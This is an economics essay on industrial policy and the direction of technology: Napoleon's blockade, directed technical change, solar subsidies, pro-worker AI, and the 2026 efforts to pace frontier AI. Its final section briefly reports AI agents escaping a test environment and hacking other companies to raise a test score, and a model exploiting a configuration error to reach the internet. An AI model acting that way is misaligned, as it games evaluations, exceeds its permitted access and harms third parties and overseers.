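Napoleon's wars affected French cotton spinning roughly as an industrial policy might have. From 1806 he tried to ruin Britain by closing Europe's ports to its goods. Smugglers got round the blockade, but they had to use longer routes. British goods that had once crossed the Channel now often came in through southern Europe, so northern France gained much more protection from British competition than the south did.

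Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that mechanised spinning expanded more in regions with more of this accidental protection, and that these regions were still ahead in spinning long after the wars ended. An earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2015), adds that spinning firms in these regions were also more productive per worker. A still earlier version, Juhász (2014), notes that in 1850 France and Belgium had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries that had not had this protection, and concludes that adoption was "far from inevitable".

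This argument is right about where and when mechanised spinning took hold. It is less convincing about whether spinning would have taken hold without protection, because other countries on the Continent mechanised theirs later in the century. The protected regions' lead in industrial output per head also lasted only until some point in the second half of the nineteenth century, as an economist who believes in a single stable path would expect.

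Napoleon wanted to hurt Britain and was glad to help French manufacturers, but he didn't choose to protect northern France more than the south. That difference came from the routes smugglers happened to find. Since nobody had picked the regions for their promise, the episode is useful evidence about protection, but it is a case of chance rather than steering. Meiji Japan couldn't have copied this protection, because treaties with the Western powers held its tariffs to around 5% until the end of the nineteenth century.

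### Following and leading

Japan, South Korea and the Soviet Union all knew their goals were possible because other countries had already achieved them. Korean planners treated Japan's long-range economic plan of 1958 almost as a blueprint. Japanese spinners could buy translations of British machine makers' catalogues. Foresight is one of the hardest requirements for steering an economy, but a country that is catching up can get it from the countries ahead.

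Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that arguments for protecting infant industries work only for countries behind the technological frontier. Protection gives firms time to learn what foreigners already know. American steelmakers have already had every chance to learn, so it is hard to see how more time would help them.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had helped the country catch up in steel, cars and memory chips. In 1982 it launched a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers based on logical inference. The engineers built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them because cheap general-purpose computers had improved faster than the planners expected.

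Having a model to copy isn't enough, though. Steel was a familiar product in 1958, but Mao had the whole country try a new method at once, making it in backyards. Many other governments protected infant industries that never became competitive, and Japan and South Korea are famous partly because they succeeded. Research evaluating nineteenth-century industrial policies is growing but still thin, according to Juhász and Steinwender's *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, so nobody can say what share of those policies worked.

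### Changing what inventors are paid for

A government at the technological frontier can't copy anyone, but it may not need to know which machines to build. It can make one broad kind of research pay better than another and leave inventors to develop the machines. The theory of directed technical change describes how this works. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied it to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), and economists have used the same approach to study other choices, including whether to develop technology that helps workers or replaces them.

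In their model, scientists choose between improving clean technology (*c*) and dirty technology (*d*). The relative reward for clean research is

Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d).

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, *p* is the price of the energy or other input that the technology produces, *L* is the number of workers producing it, and *A* is how good the existing technology is. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on machines.

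The price term favours whichever technology is behind, because its product is scarcer and sells for more. The number of workers represents the size of the market, because an inventor can sell more machines to a bigger industry. The last term, past knowledge, favours the leading technology, because a 10% improvement is worth more on a better machine.

Which effect wins depends on how easily buyers can switch between clean and dirty inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input reduces its relative use by 3%. If projects of both kinds are equally likely to succeed, and one ignores the small gains from the current round of research, the whole formula reduces to

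Π_c/Π_d ≈ (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Suppose α is one third and clean technology is half as good as dirty. If ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3 and clean research is only 40% as profitable as dirty research, so scientists work on dirty technology and the gap is wider the next year. If ε is 0.5, meaning that people need both inputs together, the exponent is −1/3 and clean research is 26% more profitable, so clean technology catches up without help.

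Easy substitution therefore locks the economy into dirty technology, but it also allows a temporary subsidy to shift the economy to clean technology. In the example, the government has to multiply the reward for clean research by a little over 2.5 to make scientists switch. If they then improve clean technology by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, the two are level after 35 years. After that, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it, and path dependence favors clean technology. If the government waits ten years to start, while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, clean technology needs 45 years of support instead of 35.

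A temporary subsidy isn't enough if the clean and dirty inputs are only weak substitutes, which means an ε between 1 and 1.5 when α is one third. Scientists would still move to clean research, but the economy would use more of the dirty input as it grew richer. Solar power seems to be a close substitute for coal at noon but a poor one at midnight, so the right value of ε depends partly on batteries. Acemoglu and his co-authors also recommend a carbon tax, because a research subsidy alone doesn't cut this year's emissions.

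### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues tested whether inventors in the car industry respond this way. They collected patents from about 3,400 firms and individual inventors, and counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and firms sell in different places, so each firm faces its own mix of fuel prices.

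They estimated that a firm facing fuel prices 10% higher produced nearly 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones (elasticities of 0.97 and −0.57). Firms also tended to continue with whatever they and other inventors in the same countries had worked on before. The theory predicts both results.

Suppose an industry files 100 clean and 300 dirty patents a year. If fuel prices rise by 40%, these elasticities imply about 139 clean patents and 248 dirty ones. Dirty research is still ahead at first, but each year's patents add to the knowledge the next year's inventors use. In the study's simulation, fuel prices about 40% above their 2005 level would have let clean technology overtake dirty in about 15 years.

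Firms may have patented hybrids that they never meant to sell. The estimates also come from price differences that were modest compared with the change a government would need to remake the industry. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a government can redirect research at the frontier. Here a fuel tax alone could do it, and the officials who set the tax didn't have to know anything about batteries.

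### Who made solar power cheap?

Drago used solar power as his example when he argued that investment can change costs. In the mid-1970s a solar panel cost more than $100 per watt in today's money. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents per watt. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010 and 41% less than electricity from the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants. Solar produced about 7% of the world's electricity that year, according to the research group Ember.

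*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), by the energy policy researcher Gregory Nemet, shows that several countries did this in turn with solar power. The United States paid for much of the early research and bought panels for satellites. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents for every kilowatt-hour they sold, for 20 years, and added the cost to everyone's electricity bills. The guarantee created a mass market, and Chinese companies, some founded by engineers who had trained in Australia, borrowed heavily with help from local governments to build factories to supply it.

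Nobody designed this sequence, and the countries didn't get everything they paid for. Germany helped to steer the technology, but it didn't control who gained from it. German politicians who backed the law wanted cheap clean power and German jobs making panels. Several of the largest German manufacturers later went bankrupt, while China came to make more than 80% of the world's panels.

One objection is that solar panel costs would have fallen without the subsidies. Panel prices have dropped by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced has doubled, and supporters of subsidies take this to mean that building panels makes them cheaper. But lower prices also lead people to build more panels, and some improvements came from elsewhere, such as the chip industry's work on silicon. The economist William Nordhaus has warned that these influences are very hard to separate statistically,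 and that ignoring the problem leads people to exaggerate how much manufacturers learn from production.

We can roughly estimate how much the objection matters. Suppose that with subsidies, capacity doubles every two and a half years and costs fall by 93% in 30 years, and that without them, capacity would have doubled every five years.

| Why costs fell | Time to reach the same cost without subsidies |
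|---|---|
| Entirely because of production | 60 years |
| Half production, half outside progress | 40 years |
| Entirely because of outside progress | 30 years |

There is some evidence for the middle row. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American weapons production in the Second World War, when the government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. They found that production experience and general progress over time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. For solar panels, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the decline in their cost between 1980 and 2012. That figure depends on treating most private research and larger factories as results of market growth, and companies would presumably have done some of that without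 subsidies.

If half is about right, the subsidies in this example brought cheap solar power forward by ten years. A determinist can fairly say that they changed only when it arrived. But without them, a country that needed new power stations during those ten years would probably have built more coal plants, which often run for 40 years or longer.

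## Can AI be directed towards helping workers rather than replacing them?

A fuel tax can redirect research because officials know which fuels pollute. A government that wanted inventors to develop AI that helps workers would have to know which kinds of AI do that, which is much harder to tell from the technology itself.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) is the fullest attempt to say which kinds of technology help workers. It defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. Expertise here means the know-how for a particular task, such as welding or translating. It commands high pay only if the task is worth something and few people can do it. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both prevent collisions,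 but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies by how they affect workers' share of income and the value of expertise.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
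| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
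| Task-creating: people have new work to do | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Up | Up |

A better tool can hurt the workers who use it. Suppose electricians each wire ten sockets a day at $30 a socket and earn $300. A faster tool lets them each wire 15. If customers want many more sockets when the price drops, it may settle at $25, and each electrician earns $375. If customers want only a few more, some electricians leave the trade, the price may fall to $18, and those who remain earn $270 for wiring 15 sockets instead of ten.

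New tasks avoid this problem because they call for know-how that few people have yet. They have also been very common: more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and colleagues go too far in calling new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker". Since 1980 automation has mostly taken factory and office jobs, while much of the new work has been in professions that require more schooling. Workers as a group may gain from that, but a typist who loses her job usually lacks the schooling to become a data scientist.

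To show how design matters, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for training. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder faults, though novices with the same tool may compete with more experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing trade with few experts so far. Only the spacecraft tool raises the value of some people's expertise without threatening anyone else's.

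Their best-supported real example is more modest. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings or find a flat in a large complex. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders than others with similar experience and got more bad reviews. They still worked longer hours and stayed in the job longer, which suggests that they had few other options. In 2024 developers at one delivery platform added a voice chatbot to the couriers' app. It reads aloud what the courier types and transcribes what the customer says. Chen and colleagues found that the gap in reviews closed and that the hearing-impaired couriers then outperformed the others, as you would expect given their greater experience.

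The chatbot removed a barrier but didn't create a new task. It looks more like an expertise-levelling tool, since it helps some couriers compete with others. The platform built it on its own initiative, so it is weak evidence that the market neglects such tools.

### Why would firms choose the wrong machines?

If assisting workers makes them more productive, firms should want to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues nonetheless judge that most AI investment goes towards automation, though they admit they have no authoritative figures and rely on anecdotes.

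Their best explanation concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays an experienced worker $30 an hour because her knowledge is hard to replace, and her next-best job would pay $20 for work worth $20. A machine can do her present job for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. Managers in conflict with a union have another reason to automate.

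Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation software to big employers, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among computer scientists in which the field's highest goal is a machine that exceeds every human ability.

They propose nine kinds of policy. In health care and education, where the American government pays for much of the work, they want it to set goals for AI and buy tools that support nurses and teachers. The government would need its own AI experts to do this. They also want research grants for AI that works well with people, and prize competitions for firms. The other five change the rules for private business: equal taxes on labour and machines, stricter antitrust enforcement, more say for workers over how employers use AI, legal protection for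 people whose work companies use to train AI, and looser licensing, so that a nurse with a good tool could do more of what doctors do now.

Public money can change what hospitals buy. In 2009 Congress created payments for hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, and the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. But officials could easily check whether a hospital had electronic records, and they would find it much harder to check whether an AI tool had made a nurse's expertise more valuable.

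The economist Joshua Gans calls the proposals a "laundry list" and complains that they aren't based on anything the market gets wrong. With fossil fuels, economists could point to pollution that nobody paid for, but he can't find an equivalent here. His criticism is fair to several items, since a government might want more AI experts whatever private firms were doing, but less fair to the proposal as a whole. The firm that replaces its $30 worker even though the two are worse off in total, and a tax system that makes a worker cost more than a machine that uses more resources, are both examples of what he asks for.

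### Can anyone tell in advance?

Gans also finds a paradox in the definition, because expanding what workers can do normally makes expertise less scarce and therefore less valuable. Universal schooling took away the advantage of the few who could already read and write, yet hardly anyone thinks it was bad for workers.

The value of expertise depends on demand as well as scarcity. The job title "data scientist" dates only from 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Both their numbers and the demand for them had grown from almost nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling technologies ambiguous, not harmful. Schooling fails their test for being unambiguously pro-worker but still helps most workers, so governments shouldn't use that test alone to decide what to subsidise.

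The test is also hard to apply to a tool that nobody has used yet. Software that suggests a suitable lesson for each group of pupils might make teachers more valuable, but it might also let less qualified people teach or let one teacher take a larger class. Acemoglu and colleagues, who are helping to develop such a tool, write only that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers".

The same software can serve opposite purposes. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest have built an assistant that gives cleaners advice on each job and uses a camera to check that they have finished. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers through an app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same, and they consider only the cleaners' assistant potentially pro-worker, because of its designers' intentions. They concede that employers might find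 it more profitable to use the assistant as Amazon uses its app. So a government could fund software to coach cleaners and employers could use it to police them.

A technology's effect on jobs can also change over time. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, gives cases in which technologies expected to destroy jobs created work. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation helped launch ride-hailing.

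American banks have cut teller jobs since around 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones. Ride-hailing opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car, but it made knowledge of the streets nearly worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Driverless taxis now threaten the jobs themselves. An official asking in 2000 whether navigation software would be good for drivers would have needed different answers for different decades and different groups of drivers.

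Such surprises are a strong argument against subsidising particular tools for the jobs they are supposed to create, but a much weaker one against taxing labour and machines equally, which requires no forecast. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) goes further than either critic, rejecting nearly the whole proposal and defending technology that displaces workers.

### Agents against tools

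Even if a government picks the right tools, something else might replace them. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect agents, AI systems that do whole jobs on their own, to outcompete tools that assist workers. In their room-cleaning example, a thousand robots can do the work without any cleaners, whereas a company that gives its cleaners vacuums or robotic arms still needs a person in every room.

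The human part of a job limits what a tool can add. If a person must do a fraction *h* of the work and the tool does the rest instantly, output per person can rise to at most 1/*h* times its original level. For example, if a room takes an hour to clean and a cleaner must still do six minutes of that work, each cleaner can clean ten rooms an hour, so cleaning a thousand rooms in an hour takes a hundred cleaners.

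But scale helps only if robots cost less per room than a cleaner with a vacuum. Otherwise, a company that uses them to clean a thousand rooms at once would lose money. Mistakes add to the cost, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will more often do well as a collaborator. A doctor can benefit from a tool that is sometimes wrong, but patients wouldn't want a robotic surgeon that sometimes makes mistakes.

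The two arguments fit into one formula. Suppose a worker costs *w* per job and makes no mistakes, while a machine costs *m*, fails with probability *p*, and does damage worth *L* when it fails. The machine is cheaper if *m* + *pL* < *w*, which means

*p* < (*w* − *m*)/*L*.

If a worker costs $20 per job, a machine costs $5 and a botched hotel room costs $50 to fix, the machine can fail almost 30% of the time and still be cheaper. If a mistake on an aircraft costs $50,000, the machine is cheaper only if it fails less than about once in 3,300 jobs.

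So assistance should last longest where mistakes are expensive, but its advantage shrinks as machines become more reliable. Researchers disagree about how soon that will happen. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that AI able to make all human expertise superfluous is distant, while Barnett and colleagues think full automation is coming whatever anyone prefers. The formula also suggests that firms will automate too early if they don't pay for all the damage their machines do. A liability law, which is not among the nine policies, could correct this without anyone having to guess which tools help workers.

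### How large a tax would it take?

Suppose a task costs $20 when a worker does it and $22 when a machine does. Without taxes, an employer would keep the worker. A 25% payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $25, so the employer buys the machine, even though it uses $2 more of the country's resources. If the government taxes workers and machines at the same rate, the employer keeps the worker and the country saves the $2.

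American taxes favour automation over employing people. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017.

Now suppose engineers make the machine cheaper. The table shows how heavily the government would then have to tax it to make it as expensive as a worker on whom the employer pays no payroll tax.

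| Cost of the machine per task | Tax needed to match a $20 worker |
|---|---|
| $22 | None |
| $19 | 5% |
| $16 | 25% |
| $10 | 100% |
| $5 | 300% |

With the payroll tax still in place, the $5 machine would need a tax of 400%. So tax policy can decide which method employers choose only while the two cost nearly the same. A 300% tax would make the country spend $20 on something it could get for $5, and foreign firms that didn't pay the tax could undercut those that did. It would also give every employer a strong reason to avoid the tax by classifying the machine as something else, which is easier with software than with a robot.

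A modest tax may matter only for a short time. If the machine's cost fell by 30% a year, it would go from $22 to about $5 in a little over four years. Acting early could have an effect beyond the immediate change in price because, according to the theory of directed technical change, inventors improve what sells. Firms that buy the $22 machine for tax reasons help pay for the research that leads to the $5 one. Equal taxes would remove those customers, although buyers in other countries might take their place.

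South Korea has tried something similar on a small scale. In 2018 it cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms, according to ITIF (2026). A $100 robot that had cost a firm $93 after the credit now cost $97, about 4% more. Citing a study by Svea Hotmann and colleagues, ITIF reports that the affected industries installed fewer robots. If the smaller credit was the reason, many of the purchases that firms gave up must have been close calls, like the $22 machine. But fewer robots doesn't show that workers got more jobs or better pay, and ITIF argues that such taxes discourage a technology that raises productivity.

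### Steering or sharing

When the machine costs $5, a government could let it do the work and give the displaced worker some of the $15 saved. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) use a theoretical model to study when steering innovation is better than redistributing income. They find that steering is more beneficial when the social safety net is less efficient.

Suppose, for example, that an economy can develop a technology that replaces workers, which gives workers 40 and owners 80, or one that assists them, which gives workers 60 and owners 50. Replacing workers produces more in total (120 against 110). If the government can move income without loss, it should choose replacement and transfer 20 from owners to workers, leaving each group with 60. But evasion, administration or weaker incentives to invest may mean that only a fraction *e* of each dollar taken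 from owners reaches workers. Owners then have to give up 20/*e* for workers to receive 20, which leaves owners with more than 50 only if *e* is above two thirds. If *e* is lower, assisting workers leaves owners with more and still gives workers 60.

If the replacing technology then improves until it gives owners 180 and workers only 20, while the assisting one stays the same, workers need another 40 to reach 60. If half of every dollar is lost in the transfer, the owners pay 80 and keep 100, twice what they would get from the assisting technology. Redistribution is now much better, even though the safety net is no more efficient than before.

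This matches Korinek and Stiglitz's general finding that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology devalues labour, presumably because poorer workers need the help more. Beyond a critical threshold, the benefits of steering decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Innovation should then aim more at human well-being and less at making labour productive. Korinek argues in an earlier memo that steering is also worthwhile because jobs can give people a sense of meaning as well as an income. If so, the threshold comes later than a purely financial calculation implies.

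Their criteria for a good innovation also differ from those of Acemoglu and colleagues. They ask how well it complements labour, how large a part labour plays in making the goods concerned, and how poor the affected workers are. A tool that helped cleaners at the expense of surgeons could score well on these criteria but would be ambiguous under the five-part scheme. In an early draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) gave intelligent assistants that make workers more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation. Whether such assistants are labour-friendly depends on what happens to prices, as the example of the electricians shows.

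The model can't show where the threshold is in a real economy. Whether the owners would agree to the transfer also matters. A government that lets the replacing technology spread on the promise of redistribution may later be unable to collect the 80.

### Are people using AI to assist or to automate?

So far, people use AI both to help with tasks and to take them over. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies samples of conversations as automated if the user hands over a task ("translate this into French") and collaborative if the user works on it with Claude. In January 2025, 57% of conversations on Anthropic's website were collaborative, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Automation briefly overtook collaboration later that year. By November 2025, Anthropic found that 52% were collaborative and 45% automated, and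 PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the collaborative share at 53% for February 2026.

These figures show no steady rise in automation, but they cover a shrinking part of what people do with AI. Anthropic finds that automated use dominates when businesses connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use it. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical session that produces one in Claude Code, a product for programmers, contains a single instruction.

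However, people stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote more in each turn. Anthropic interprets this as closer to assisting workers than replacing them.

The split is a weaker guide to the effect on jobs than it seems, though. A manager who works closely with Claude on a translation counts as collaborating, but may have stopped paying a translator. Handing over all her paperwork counts as automating for a nurse, who may then have more time for patients. The data also come from one company, which uses its own model to classify them.

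### Are young workers losing out?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

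Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations.

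The finding most relevant to the pro-worker proposal is that these declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to complement workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. We would expect this pattern if the direction of technology mattered. But occupations were not assigned to these uses at random, and employment in those that are easy to automate may have fallen for other reasons.

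Economists at Google have offered one such reason, attributing the original findings to interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also report that it remains when they control for exposure to higher rates and for remote work, or leave out technology firms. According to SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November that year.

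Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for it. Something other than AI could be hurting recent graduates, or AI could be hurting them by reproducing the textbook knowledge they were hired for. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody yet knows how much it contributes.

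If it is, the pattern is a problem for the hope that assistive tools will help junior staff. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the mechanics' assistant they imagine to be particularly useful to junior staff, who could do work that now takes years of experience. But in the payroll data, these are the workers employers have hired less. Experienced workers seem safer because they know things that aren't in textbooks, but they learned those things in junior jobs.

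## Can the pace of AI be controlled?

Young workers, schools and employers would adapt more easily to AI if it advanced more slowly. In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies said publicly that it was advancing too fast, and two of the companies stopped some of their work. That year is the best test so far of whether anyone can control the pace, though it is a short one.

### Pledges and pauses

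In February, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the adoption game, in which a player who abstains alone does worst.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The accident changed some minds, and a week after OpenAI disclosed it, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)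 quotes their request that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for those tools to be used yet.

OpenAI slowed down a little. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and shifted resources towards safety. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the whole frontier looked "sort of paused", with no formal agreement. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

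On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements didn't commit anyone to a particular speed. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security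 concerns.

OpenAI's next pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies had presumably trained these models already, so the launches don't show whether either company slowed down, but there is no sign that either stopped to match OpenAI.

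The Wall Street Journal reported during the pause that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people, but announced no matching delay.

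| Action | How long | Did rivals match it? | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Partly: Anthropic paused its riskier training | Two companies' schedules |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models (September) | 11 days | No sign of it | One company's schedule |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No new date reported at the time | No sign of it | One product |
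| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Not by early December | One company's schedule |

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose four companies would reach some level of ability after 10, 11, 12 and 13 months. If the leader stops for six weeks, the second company gets there first, one month later than the leader would have. If the second company had been only a week behind, the delay would be one week. The delay would be the full six weeks only if all the companies close behind paused too.

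Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. The company had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks earlier (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Perhaps investors expected the delay to be too short to matter, or expected regulation to suit a large company that had asked for it. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but outsiders can't check how large that was.

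Government policy and corporate spending mostly worked against slowing AI down. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to stifle AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to the Financial Times. They made those plans before Amodei's essay, so the figure doesn't reflect their response to it, but companies that have just bought that many chips will want to use them.

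### How much does a 14-day wait slow things down?

Anthropic also promised in November to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

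The true delay would be shorter still, because researchers can go on using the old model while they wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

*W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

With *s* at 1.5, a 14-day wait delays each generation by less than five days, for a total of 28 days over six generations. With *s* at 4, the same wait adds 63 days in total, and a 90-day wait adds 405. The rule therefore causes the most delay when self-improvement is fast, which is when Amodei wants it to. At its legal length, it could provide roughly the "extra year or two" that he hopes for, but only if *s* is large and every company close to the frontier obeys.

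Anthropic can end the wait whenever it likes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Even a firmer pledge ended in February.

### Which rules are binding?

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law so far. It covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. Companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order a model off the European market. This gives the Commission much more power over what companies sell in Europe than over what they train and use inside their own offices in California, where the July incident began.

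California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both are binding, but neither limits how fast a company may train models. A company can also comply without changing much. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California and kept a different one that it treats as the real one.

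The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a promise that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. That might prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit either country. China has called the American talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

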